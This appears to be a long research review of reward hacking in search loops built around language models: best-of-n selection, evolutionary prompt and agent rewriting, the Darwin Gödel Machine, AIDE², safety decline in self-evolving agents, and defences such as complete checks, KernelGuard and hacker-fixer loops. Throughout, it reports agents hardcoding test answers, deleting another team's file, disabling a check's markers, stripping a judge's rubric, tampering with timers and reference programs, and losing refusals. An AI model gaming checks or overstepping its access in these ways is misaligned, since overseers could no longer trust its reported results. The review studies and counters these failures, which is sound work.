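These rates also include behaviour that doesn't exploit a score. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. An outer loop would favour this deletion only if its score rewarded free space. But the rates roughly show where a search starts, and the differences between good models matter less in a search than they seem to. By the best-of-n formula, 100 samples can turn a rate of 0.8% into 55% and a rate of 4.1% into more than 98%.

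An earlier benchmark, *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), shows how much the rate of gaming depends on the task. It gave coding agents hard programming problems in a folder where they could read and edit the tests. On 145 clearly stated problems, Codex with GPT-5 hardcoded test answers in 0.7% of runs, Claude Code with Sonnet 4 in 2.1%, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro in none. On nine problems whose tests rejected valid answers, the rates were 44%, 33% and 22%, in the same order. One of those problems asked for any pair of numbers with a certain property, but for one input the test accepted only 20250126 and 1, so an agent could hardly pass without copying the answer.

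Selecting only runs that pass the tests can also reduce the share of shortcuts. On the clear problems, 33 of Claude Code's 145 runs either hardcoded answers or used a method that couldn't solve the problem in general. Only seven of these passed the visible tests, compared with 63 legitimate attempts, so keeping only the runs that passed would have cut the share of shortcuts from 23% to 10%. On the nine flawed problems, Codex hardcoded answers in four, and all four passed, so the same filter would have raised the share from four in nine to four in seven.

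These numbers are very small, and a loop chooses among attempts at one problem, not across many, but they fit the test. For a search, the relevant base rate is the rate of exploits that work. Selecting by score removed most shortcuts on the clear problems because they didn't score well. On the flawed problems, selection favoured hardcoding, because Codex's hardcoded answers passed every time while two of its five other attempts failed.

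### Were the models ever well-behaved?

Someone could object that the search loop doesn't weaken the model's constraints. A best-of-n search returns only text that the model wrote in response to an unchanged prompt. If the winning program cheats, the model already had some tendency to cheat, and the search just drew enough samples to reveal it. On this view, we should stop calling such a model aligned and train a better one.

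If a model's good behaviour is easily lost, it may never have been very deep. A model that cheats in 62.8% of runs does not need a search to make it cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under ordinary prompts, all but one cheated, in ways such as looking up published solutions or reading the answer from the testing system. Explicit instructions and warnings reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more with them. In Vaid's experiments, a single sentence about acceptance made a mostly honest model cheat almost half the time.

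The objection confuses the base rate with the selected rate, which is the probability that the program the search returns contains the exploit. Suppose a thousand people each toss a fair coin ten times and a newspaper prints only the result with the most heads. There is a 62% chance that it prints ten heads. Any of the coins could have produced that result, but that doesn't make them biased. The newspaper keeps printing runs of ten heads because it chooses from a thousand people's results. In the same way, a base rate of 0.8% can't by itself explain a selected rate of 55%. A model that is adequate for someone who takes one answer may be unusable in a search that takes thousands.

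The objection also assumes that an exploit reveals a willingness to cheat. In Georgiev and colleagues' triangle problem, the model didn't know what its lists of numbers were for, so honesty couldn't have prevented the exploit. Defining a well-behaved model as one that never writes a program with an exploitable error would make the term cover competence and luck as well as intentions, and no model would qualify.

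So the objection is right about some models and some exploits. How much of the gaming was there at the start has to be measured for each loop. Wahi suggests reporting the average proxy gap before optimisation separately from its growth during optimisation. That separates the initial gaming from its amplification, but doesn't show how much of the amplification comes from selection and how much from the changing prompt.

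### An experiment that would separate the causes

A suitable experiment needs tasks on which software can recognise the exploit with certainty. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applies Roth and colleagues' method of planting detectable exploits to a leading benchmark of coding and terminal tasks. The researchers would have to check every candidate, not just the winner, and run the same model under four conditions:

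| | Return a random candidate | Return the top scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Base rate | Adds selection |
| Prompts taken from late in an evolutionary run | Adds inherited context | Adds both |

If the model was never well-behaved, the rate will be high with the original prompt and a randomly chosen sample, and the other conditions will add little. If selection is responsible, the winner's rate will rise with the number of samples while the rate per sample stays the same. If the context is responsible, the rate per sample will rise with the late prompts, as it did when Vaid's agents saw an accepted cheat.

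The researchers should then repeat the whole evolutionary run with an evaluator that gives the exploit no points. If the survival test is right, the exploit should stay about as rare as it was at the start. If it becomes common anyway, the cause must be something other than its score, such as a tendency of the model to add the exploit when it revises its own code.

Most of this would take little compute. A single pool of samples from the original prompt gives the base rate, and random subsets of it show what best-of-n would return for many values of n. But the pool has to be large, and each task needs its own. To be 95% confident that a rate is below 0.1%, the researchers would need about 3,000 samples without a single exploit. Claude Opus 5.5's 84 clean cases can't rule out a true rate of 3.5%, and at that rate best-of-100 could return the exploit 97% of the time.

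## Loops that rewrite prompts and agents

A user who finds an exploit in an evolved program can discard that program. Doing so is harder when the outer loop searches for a better prompt, memory or code around the model. The candidate is part of the agent, and its score depends on how the agent does across a set of tasks. The model's weights don't change, but an exploit in the winning candidate can affect everything the agent does afterwards.

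The limit on best-of-n gives little protection here. Choosing among 100 prompts makes any one prompt at most 100 times as likely, but the chosen prompt can make a particular answer more likely by almost any factor. Suppose a model writes a prompt recommending a shortcut once in 10,000 attempts. Best-of-100 returns such a prompt at most 1% of the time, but when it does, the agent may take the shortcut on every later task, even if it almost never did so before.

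The search can also edit the instructions, so they are no longer a fixed constraint. Wahi points out that text has one advantage over weights, which is that people can read it, compare versions and restore an old one. But people can't reliably tell what a change will do by reading it, and one added line can alter an agent's behaviour far more than a long addition.

### Prompts that follow the judge

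*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such loops in production, mostly on agents that review contracts. One language model rewrote an agent's prompt, and the loop kept rewrites that scored well. In many of the tests, each case included a contract clause and a human reviewer's decision, flagged passage and reason. The agent received a separate score for each of these three parts, and a second language model judged whether the agent's reason matched the reviewer's.

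This judge gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms. The rewriting model produced a prompt that made the agent open every explanation with a stock preamble full of these terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in identifying defects did not change.

The original 23.1% was probably too low. Wahi also describes a judge that failed a correct explanation because it lacked a standard phrase, so some of the explanations that passed after the change may have deserved to pass before it. Even so, the loop recorded a huge improvement in an agent that was no better at its main job. The figures must also rest on few cases. The test suites had between 9 and 100 cases, and none has a size that could give both percentages, so the number of explanations judged probably differed between the two runs. (For example, 3 of 13 and 12 of 15 would fit.)

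Bad data led to a more damaging edit. A bug had labelled some unacceptable contracts as acceptable, including one that lacked legally required tax clauses. The agent lost marks for correctly flagging the omission. The rewriting model then deleted the tax rules from the prompt, because this made the agent agree with the faulty label. An agent with that prompt would probably miss the same problem in other contracts.

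An early version of another loop tuned a judge's prompt to bring its ratings of software closer to experts' ratings. The rewriting model replaced the whole scoring rubric with the placeholder "[...Core Rubrics...]". The judge then wrote prose without any ratings, and the scoring program filled in a 3 out of 5 for each missing rating. The experts' ratings were closer on average to a constant 3 than to the original judge's ratings, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop selected the prompt without the rubric. A person discovered this during an audit. Models often abbreviate unchanged text when rewriting, so the replacement may well have been accidental.

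Changing how the judge works can change what the loop exploits. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) tested a judge that has to answer each question itself before it grades a candidate's answer. Candidates could no longer gain from how they presented their work, so the search converged on the judge's own answers, including the wrong ones. On a task the judge couldn't solve, this design made the results worse in both runs.

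Prompt loops can also produce real improvements. On Wahi's largest suite, one optimisation pass raised the pass rate by 11.1 points (nine cases) on the 81 cases available for rewriting the prompt and by 10.5 points (two cases) on 19 held-out cases. Wahi thinks such similar gains are unlikely to be a coincidence, but a gain of two cases is small, even if repeating an unchanged test usually moved the result by at most one. All these results come from single runs on one family of models, inside systems that Wahi can't release. Wahi also warns that the collection of failures doesn't show how common each type is.

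### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, let agents rewrite their own code. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that changes itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead. It starts with one simple coding agent, made of a frozen language model and tools for running commands and editing files. In each round:

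1. The system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. That agent studies the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It edits its own code to add the feature.
4. The system tests the new agent and stores it if it can still edit code.

Over 80 rounds, the search raised the share of problems solved on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in Python projects, from 20% to 50%. Its best agent also solved 28.9% of the tasks in Polyglot, a multi-language programming benchmark not used in the search, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. So most of the improvement seems to have been real.

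The gaming occurred in a separate experiment meant to fix a fault in the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote a tool call and a result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one log it reported that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds, but no tests had run. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's account of the project, adds that such invented logs stayed in the model's context, so the model later treated its changes as having passed the tests.

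To detect the fault, the researchers had the agent's code write markers into the log whenever it used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model must have been imitating a tool call. An agent could earn up to one point per task for showing no such imitation. If it showed none, it could earn up to one more point for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over three tasks, so the maximum was 2.

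The search ran for 150 rounds. Agent 96 scored 1.67 without gaming, and its lineage had tried measures such as deleting invented tool results from the text. Agent 114 reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, without fixing the fault. Its code no longer wrote the markers, so the check could not find any in the model's text.

The researchers had told the agents not to change the markers and had hidden the checking functions from them. Hiding those functions seems to have helped, since Zhang and colleagues saw gaming more often when agents could read them, though they give no rates. But the check relied on evidence from code the agents could edit.

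It is hard to tell whether agent 114's parent meant to cheat when it replaced the markers with a tidier, structured record of each tool call. A careless programmer might have made the same edit while cleaning up the log. Either way, agent 114 got a perfect score, which made it a likely parent for later agents. The researchers caught the problem by tracing the changes from one agent to the next. The experiment covered only three tasks and used a model that is now long out of date, so it shows that such a search can remove its own check, but not how often this happens.

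### Whether safety behaviour declines

An agent can also change without competing against other versions, for example by saving notes about its past tasks. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested how this and other kinds of updating affect safety. They measured two agents' responses to requests for harmful code before and after the agents had adapted to ordinary programming work:

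| What changed | Requests refused | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of strategies from earlier tasks (Qwen3-Coder-480B) | 99.4% → 54.4% | 0.6% → 20.6% |
| Workflow, the sequence of model calls (Qwen2.5-72B) | 36.3% → 5.6% | 54.4% → 83.1% |

The first agent had spent three rounds fixing bugs from SWE-bench and summarising what worked. These summaries were in its prompt when it received the harmful requests. The comparison agent had no memory, so we can't tell how much of the decline came from the advice and how much from a longer prompt about programming. When the researchers told the first agent to treat its memories only as references, its refusal rate recovered to 66.9%. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found a similar decline in agents that did household tasks in a simulation. The decline began early and did not reverse, even though every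 stored experience came from a harmless task.

The second agent's workflow came from a 20-round search. It began with one call to the model and ended with three separate attempts and a step that chose among them, which is close to best-of-3. If the attempts were independent and the last step returned a refusal only when all three were refusals, the refusal rate would fall from 36.3% to 0.363³, or 4.8%. The measured rate was 5.6%, so choosing among three attempts could explain most of the decline, even if the model was as likely to refuse each time as before. However, the researchers sampled with little randomness, which makes repeated attempts similar, so the match may be partly a coincidence. They did see the last step favour more detailed answers that were also more harmful. In one case, it chose a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed messages.

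Memories also led to gaming. Shao and colleagues gave seven models records of earlier actions and customer ratings, followed by a new request. If refunds had earned high ratings, for instance, a model might offer a refund that nobody had asked for. On average, the models took such shortcuts against the interests of users or their employers in 71.8% of cases, and they never did so without the memories. The researchers wrote these 40 cases by hand, so the results don't show how often ordinary memories would have this effect. In a simulation where an agent built up its own memory over 100 rounds, its safety was stable until it suddenly collapsed at round 60, shortly after the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating.

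The results for tools are weaker evidence of decline. In 25 cases, agents created a tool during a harmless task and then faced a riskier task, such as unpacking an archive that might overwrite system files. Eight models behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. (The figure of "over 76%" in the paper's introduction is the worst model's rate, not the average.) Models often write insecure code anyway, so this rate alone doesn't show that saving and reusing tools made them less safe. In another test, researchers inserted malicious code into software projects from the internet and asked models to package them. The best model refused only 7.28% of the time, but 69.0% of the time when prompted to consider safety. Many of the failures may therefore have happened because the model wasn't checking for danger, which is a serious weakness but not one the agent acquired by evolving.

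*SEABench* (2026) more directly compared evolved agents with the same agents before they evolved. The evolved agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%), while the originals failed none. However, those tests seem to come from a process that favoured cases where the original agent was safe. In the study's broader count, over 3,435 attempts each, the evolved agents still had more safety failures, with 1,105 (32%) against 833 (24%) for the originals. This decline in safety accompanied better performance, as task completion rose in eight of the nine combinations of model and updated component.

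### AIDE²

In the strongest counter-evidence, the agents gamed their scores less as the search went on. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe AIDE², a system from Weco AI that rewrites a research agent's code. It started from a simplified version of AIDE, the tree-search agent that Zhao and colleagues used in SpecBench, and has one search inside another:

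1. An agent receives starting code for a task, a way to measure progress and a fixed budget in dollars. The tasks involve machine learning, heuristic algorithms and the design of other agents.
2. The agent edits the code repeatedly. After each attempt it sees a **public score**, which guides its next edit.
3. When the money runs out, the agent chooses one solution to return.
4. The system gives that solution a **private score** on data that the agent never sees. The average of its private scores across all the tasks is the agent's grade.
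5. A second agent reads the code and grades of earlier agents and rewrites the code of the best one so far.
6. The system tests the rewritten agent in the same way and keeps it as the new best only if its grade is higher.

Suppose one agent tends to exploit flaws in the public score and returns solutions that score 0.95 in public and 0.40 in private. Another returns solutions that score 0.80 in public and 0.70 in private. AIDE² keeps the second agent, whereas selecting on public scores alone would favor the first. Gaming the public score therefore puts an agent at a disadvantage, unless the same trick also raises the private score.

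The private score doesn't fully remove the problem, because it becomes the proxy for the search over agents. The second agent can see the grades, and choosing the best of many noisy grades also selects for luck. The researchers therefore tested the resulting agents on benchmarks that the selection hadn't used.

The main run lasted eight days, and the system accepted seven of the 99 proposed rewrites. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749.

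To measure gaming, the researchers used GPU kernels, a type of task the search had never included. As in Weco's earlier KernelBench study, they compared each kernel's speedup on its own, which the agent saw, with its speedup inside a program training a neural network. They counted a result as gaming if the kernel was more than 1.02 times as fast on its own, but lost over half of that speedup or crashed in training. The table also shows results on ALE-Bench's programming contests and on a weather-forecasting task, where higher scores are better:

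| Agent | Gaming on kernels | ALE-Bench | Weather forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% | 1,536 | 0.262 |
| After five accepted rewrites | 39% | 1,713 | 0.798 |
| After seven accepted rewrites | 32% | 1,790 | 0.793 |
| Human-built agent | 39% | 1,511 | 0.404 |

Gaming fell while performance on the other benchmarks rose well above its starting level, so the agents don't seem to have become more honest by becoming less capable.

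The kernel test had only 38 pairs of a kernel and a training program. The percentages correspond to 21, 15, 12 and 15 pairs. The final agent leads the human-built one by three pairs, which could easily be chance. The drop from 21 to 12 is more convincing, but it is only borderline statistically significant even if we treat the pairs as independent. As in the earlier study, some of the kernels counted as gaming may be legitimate ones that make little difference in training. And since a kernel with no speedup never counts as gaming, an agent could lower its gaming rate by speeding up fewer kernels.

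### What the rewrites changed

Srikanth and colleagues say their results do not identify which rewrites reduced the gaming. One candidate is a sentence that the final agent adds to every request for code, reminding the model that a private score will decide how good the solution is and advising it to prefer robust approaches. In Wahi's loop, the prompt acquired terms the judge favoured because they raised the score. AIDE² selected on private scores, and its prompt acquired advice about generalising to unseen data.

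Another possible cause is that the final agent's prompts are much shorter. The starting agent shows the model every earlier candidate and its output, while the final one shows a summary of the original program and recent candidates. If models copy exploits in their prompts, as Vaid's experiments suggest, a shorter history should give them fewer to copy.

Another of the changes shows that a plausible explanation can still be wrong. The final agent has a rule meant to stop it from choosing a solution that got a high score by luck, but when the researchers replayed the rule on past runs, it never changed the agent's choice.

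The final agent also repaired a broken evaluator. In one task, the private scoring script crashed on every test case if a solution failed any one of them, so a solution that passed 49 of 50 would get no credit. The agent's new code included a small patch that let the script continue after a failure, which the agent described as "a narrow, low-risk intervention targeting a verified failure ...". The researchers note that the system repaired the evaluation instead of exploiting it.

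The repair made the score more accurate, as we would want from a careful researcher. But it doesn't tell us much about honesty, because the bug could only lower scores, so the honest fix was also a way to get a higher grade. The patch also shows that an agent's code could affect the script that graded it. A patch that counted failed cases as passes would also have raised the grade, and the selection rule would have favoured it just as strongly.

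The gaming results come from a single line of descent. Two further full runs accepted two and four rewrites, which shows that the search can find improvements repeatedly, but not that gaming would fall each time. The researchers work for the company that develops these agents commercially, so they have an interest in showing that self-improvement is useful and safe. Other groups would need to repeat the result before anyone relied on it.

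### Explaining the different results

Some of the disagreement disappears once we consider what each study measured. The kernel tests contained no harmful requests, so AIDE²'s final agent could have become less willing to refuse them while it also gamed its scores less. For gaming itself, much seems to depend on what the search rewarded and what the agent could see or change:

| Loop | What selection rewarded | What the agents could see or change | Outcome |
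|---|---|---|---|
| Wahi's contract reviewer | The judge's approval | The rewriting model could learn which terms the judge preferred | Explanations copied the terms |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | No sign of invented tool use | Agents could edit the code that wrote the markers | One agent removed the markers |
| AIDE² | Private scores | Agents saw only public scores while working on tasks | Less gaming on new tasks |

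What the search rewards probably matters more than what the agent can see. In Wahi's loop, copying a judge's vocabulary raised the score, so the search favoured it. AIDE² selects against gaming a public score, because doing so usually lowers an agent's grade. Hiding a score prevents an agent from deliberately aiming at it, but a search can still find an exploit by accident, as digital evolution did without any information about how its fitness functions worked. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a gamed solution got the top score even though the checking functions were hidden.

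The lost refusals need another explanation, because the programming tasks that Shao and colleagues used did not reward harmful code. An evolved program usually does one job, but an agent's prompt or memory affects its response to every request. Advice that helps the agent finish ordinary programming tasks may also make it more likely to finish harmful ones, and the agent keeps the advice because it helps with the ordinary tasks. Similar spillover may have been beneficial in AIDE², with changes that improved private scores on one set of tasks also reducing gaming on another. Unscored behaviour can therefore get better or worse, depending on which changes improve the scored work.

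Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Harmony Harness*. They evolved agents that write code and scored them on whether the code worked and whether it resisted attack. When they selected only for working code, security improved only slightly. Their full system treated security as a separate goal, and it beat other methods of evolving agents by more than 10% on both benchmarks. But it also used other new techniques and hid the attacks from the agents while they worked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding security.

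The researchers could run a cleaner test by restarting AIDE² from the same agent and selecting on public scores instead of private ones. If selection explains the fall in gaming, the fall should disappear or reverse. They could also keep selecting on private scores but let the agents see them while they work, which would show how much the secrecy matters. Each test would need several runs because the grades are noisy, and Srikanth and colleagues already describe the cost of additional runs as prohibitive.

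## Changes to the loop that reduce gaming

Gaming fell in AIDE², which selected agents on a private score. Softer or more pessimistic selection can also reduce gaming, but it misses some rare discoveries. Other remedies keep the selection rule and change other parts of the loop, such as the evaluator.

### Complete checks

A check is complete if every candidate that passes it has the property the user wants. A stronger search is then safe because it has no false winners to find. In the regret bound from Huang and colleagues, the term that grows with the number of samples is zero when the evaluator makes no errors.

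AlphaEvolve's best-known result had a check of this kind. The ordinary way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of numbers, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49 when applied twice. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve found a 48-multiplication method for matrices of complex numbers.

Each of the 48 multiplications combines a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix with a weighted sum of entries from the second. Each entry of the answer is then a weighted sum of the 48 results. To check the method, one expands these formulas and compares their coefficients with the definition of matrix multiplication. There are 4,096 coefficients, because each of the 16 entries in the answer could contain any of 16 × 16 = 256 products of one entry from each matrix. If they match exactly, the method works for every pair of matrices, not just those tested. The match must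 be exact because some formulas of this type can be approximated as closely as one likes with fewer multiplications than an exact version needs.

AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for matrix multiplication formulas. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the evaluator ran each program with several random seeds and returned the fewest multiplications it found. Keeping the best run does no harm here, because a correct formula is correct even if the program found it by luck, and anyone can check it again. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) gives a version that needs no complex numbers.

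A complete check that is too slow to run on every candidate can still certify the best one. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) is about the exponent ω, which describes how fast the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply matrices grows with their size. By an earlier theorem, any set of parameters that satisfies a certain inequality proves an upper bound on ω. The search adjusted about 7 million parameters in ordinary rounded arithmetic, and the researchers then certified the result in exact fractions. They lowered the bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177, and about 40% of the gain came from AlphaEvolve's changes to the optimiser.

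One quantity in the inequality has no exact formula, so Dupont and colleagues replaced it with an upper limit, which can only make the final bound worse. The corrected triangle evaluator used the same principle, which is useful wherever an exact calculation is impossible.

The main limitation of complete checks is that few objectives have one. For example, counting multiplications is easy, but a method with fewer multiplications may still run slowly because of its additions and memory use.

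### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Machine-checked proofs extend complete checking to much of mathematics. In the language Lean, a small program called the kernel verifies every step of a proof. An AI system can make millions of attempts, and a wrong one will not pass unless the kernel has a bug. But the kernel checks the proof only against the formal statement, which may differ from what the mathematician meant.

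*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 statements in Lean, of which 1,642 are open conjectures. Contributors have fixed 291 statements that did not express the intended mathematics. An audit of 100 statements in one test set found that 14 were unfaithful. Seven of these differed slightly in meaning from the intended statements but were at least as hard, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended.

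Even a 3% rate of faulty statements matters, because a prover selects for statements that are easy to prove. If 3% of a set of open conjectures are stated too weakly, and a prover settles all of these and 1% of the rest, about three quarters of its successes will concern the wrong statement. When the DeepMind team inspects the proofs and disproofs that automated systems produce for the collection, it mostly finds that the statements were faulty. The team therefore has people examine every result on an open conjecture.

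A proof can also change the meaning of a statement by redefining something the statement refers to, much as an AlphaEvolve program redefined the length of a list. The DeepMind team guards against this with separate tools. Settling the exact statement before anyone has a proof also helps. The collection already contained the Jacobian conjecture when a counterexample appeared in 2026, so nobody had written the statement to suit the formal proof.

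Language models cannot yet reliably replace human review of statements. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise the theory of machine learning, found three false statements that had passed several rounds of review by an AI agent. The agent kept failing to prove them and proposed increasingly large rewrites, until a person constructed counterexamples. These errors mostly wasted effort, since nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. A true statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because its proof succeeds and so doesn't reveal the mistake.

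Sometimes even a problem's original wording is unclear. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that when Kevin Barreto announced a proof by the AI system Aristotle on 4 January 2026, the problem was vaguely worded and nobody was sure what Paul Erdős had intended. Aristotle produced a further formal proof two days later, and people came to regard the problem as solved. People had to decide which question to ask, because Lean could only verify the proofs.

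### Google's guidance for AlphaEvolve

Most evaluators run the candidate's code, so they also need protection from it. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, recommends five general techniques. The other columns compare them with exploits and programs of the kinds that searches have produced:

| Technique | What it should catch | What it could miss or wrongly reject |
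|---|---|---|
| Reject code that uses certain Python names, such as `sys`, `inspect` or `exec` | Most programs that look for the evaluator's functions | Misses a list that misreports its length |
| Confirm that code outside the editable blocks is unchanged | Edits to the fixed part of the program | Misses changes made in memory during a run |
| Run the program twice on the same input and compare | Results that depend on random luck | Rejects honest searches that use randomness or stop at a time limit |
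| Check for runs that finish in microseconds | Stored answers | Misses stored answers followed by a delay; rejects very fast honest formulas |
| Keep the scoring code in a file the model can't see | Exploits planned by reading the code | Misses accidental exploits and flaws that a model can guess |

The redefined list would pass all five. A better defence is to have the candidate write its answer as plain numbers and have a separate process read and count them, so the evaluator runs none of the candidate's code while it computes the score.

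Google Cloud also recommends fixed random seeds, so that a program gets the same score every time. This prevents a program from winning through a lucky evaluation, but it also makes the test predictable, which helped candidates hardcode answers in Farahbakhsh and colleagues' load-balancing task. It seems better to use the same seeds for all the candidates in one comparison and change them for the next, though this makes scores from different rounds harder to compare.

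The guide's last safeguard is to test the winners on held-out data after the experiment. This can expose an exploit, but the effort that went into it is still wasted. Google Cloud gives no figures for how well any of these measures work.

### Penalties and partial credit

A search also needs a way to tell which failed candidates are closest to succeeding. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* suggests a score such as −10,000 for programs that fail basic validation, but advises partial credit for those that pass some of the correctness tests, so a program that passes four out of five should get 0.8. It even recommends soft penalties for hard constraints, scaled to how far the candidate is from satisfying them.

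A soft penalty still lets the search raise its score by breaking a constraint. If the score is performance minus *w* times the violation, breaking the constraint raises the score whenever each unit of violation adds more than *w* to performance. The Google guide on reward hacking warns of this and recommends a much larger *w*. A mathematician using AlphaEvolve raised the same difficulty with Bäuerle and colleagues. Partial scores would help the search, but for that problem "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". The team suggested a high penalty.

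Scoring every invalid candidate below every valid one avoids the trade altogether. For example, invalid candidates could score between −1 and 0 according to how close they are to being valid, while valid ones get positive scores for performance. The search can then still learn from near misses.

### Protection for GPU kernels

Kernel benchmarks have needed stronger isolation because kernels have exploited how evaluators use memory and measure time. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) runs candidates in a separate process, copies the inputs between runs, and checks for work hidden on extra streams and for tampering with the timer. It also clears 256 MB of the processor's cache before each timed run so a kernel can't gain speed from data left by the previous one.

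Some repairs are much simpler. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) prevents the stale-memory exploit by keeping the memory block that holds the correct answer allocated until the check is complete, so the candidate cannot receive that block. The system also tells the model not to cheat, but does not rely on this to enforce the rule.

Other exploits remain after such repairs. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) corrected the speed baseline and added hidden tests, but an audit with two language models as judges still led to six confirmed cases of reward hacking. The defences that *CompoundingKernel* (2026) lists for current kernel-search systems range from automatic detectors to rules that people enforce by hand, so there seems to be no standard solution yet.

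The best figures from real use come from *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* (Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues). KernelGuard protects public competitions in which people and coding agents submit kernels. It combines expert-written rules, a check for speeds that the hardware could not reach, and a language-model judge that can use tools. When the judge is highly confident that it has found an exploit, the system turns the finding into a fixed rule that people can read and that takes little compute to apply in later checks.

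Before KernelGuard, 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45%) were hacks. Afterwards, 152 of 40,998 (0.37%) were. This is a large improvement on live submissions, but competitors may have changed their behaviour between the two periods for other reasons. Both counts also leave out exploits that nobody recognised.

A rate of 0.37% is also less reassuring in a search. If each candidate had that chance of containing an undetected exploit that gets the top score, best-of-100 would return an exploit 31% of the time. At a rate of 3.45%, it would do so 97% of the time.

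### Agents that attack the evaluator first

Users can have agents look for the flaws before a search finds them. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how common the flaws are. They told three leading models to pass 1,968 terminal-based tasks without solving them, and the models succeeded on 323 (16%).

Their remedy is another loop:

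1. A "hacker" agent tries to pass the evaluator without doing the task.
2. A "fixer" agent changes the evaluator to block the exploit.
3. A "solver" agent attempts the task honestly, and the system keeps the change only if the solver passes.

Being able to read the evaluator's code helps the hacker a great deal. On one KernelBench task, it found from the code that the score was the reference program's running time divided by the candidate's, so it slowed down the reference program and reported a speedup of 93,862 times. None of 49 attempts by agents without access to the code used this trick. Fixers can also share repairs between tasks that use the same scoring software.

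Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with the small model Gemini 3 Flash and tested the repaired evaluators against stronger attackers. The table shows how often Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks succeeded:

| Benchmark | Type of attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Known exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench | No hints | 76% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench | Known exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench | No hints | 39% | 17% |

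Exploits may remain despite the zeros. The KernelBench attacks were a fixed set, so the attackers could not adapt to the repairs as a search would. An attack also counted only if it reported at least a 12-fold speedup, although a false twofold speedup could win a search. After 14 rounds, the loop's own hacker was still finding new exploits.

The repairs also blocked honest work. On Terminal Bench, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. On KernelBench, the loop's final evaluator rejected every honest solution because the fixer had blocked the standard function for loading custom CUDA code. The error went unnoticed because the researchers had used a fixed reference program as the solver to save time, and that program never called the function. After a further repair, the evaluator accepted 98% of Gemini's honest solutions and 92% of those from Claude Opus 4.7, and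 still blocked all the test attacks.

Such mistakes matter especially in a search for new algorithms, because unusual legitimate solutions are the most likely to break rules based on familiar ones. Some tasks can't be repaired. One asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but from inside the test environment the result looks the same as if the agent had only deleted the file.

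Developers also use this approach before training models. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) had an agent repeatedly attack its reinforcement-learning tasks and gave confirmed exploits no reward during training. The share of exploits stayed below 2% throughout. This is evidence about training, where the model learns to avoid the exploits, a benefit that a loop around a frozen model lacks.

### Keeping exploits out of the parent pool

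When an exploit gets past the evaluator, the loop can still prevent later candidates from building on it. Vesper, the search system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, has a second agent read each candidate after scoring. If the agent decides that the program exploits the evaluator, Vesper bars it from becoming a parent.

The test was to pack 26 circles in a square of side 1 and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. Each row gives averages over two runs with the same token budget, except that the last column is the better run's best valid score:

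| Model writing the programs | Shared record of past attempts | Detector | Programs | Flagged | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | Off | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | On | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | Off | 742 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | On | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | Off | 110 | – | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | On | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
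| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | Off | 90 | – | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | On | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 |

Without the detector, GPT-5.2-Codex's runs reached impossible scores of over ten billion. The detector prevented these, which made the raw scores more reliable, but it did not improve the best valid packing scores, so the paper's claim that detection improved GPT-5.2-Codex's results is only partly true. The runs with the detector also produced fewer programs, and the smaller model, which had no exploits to remove, scored lower with it. With only two runs per setting, these differences could be due to chance.

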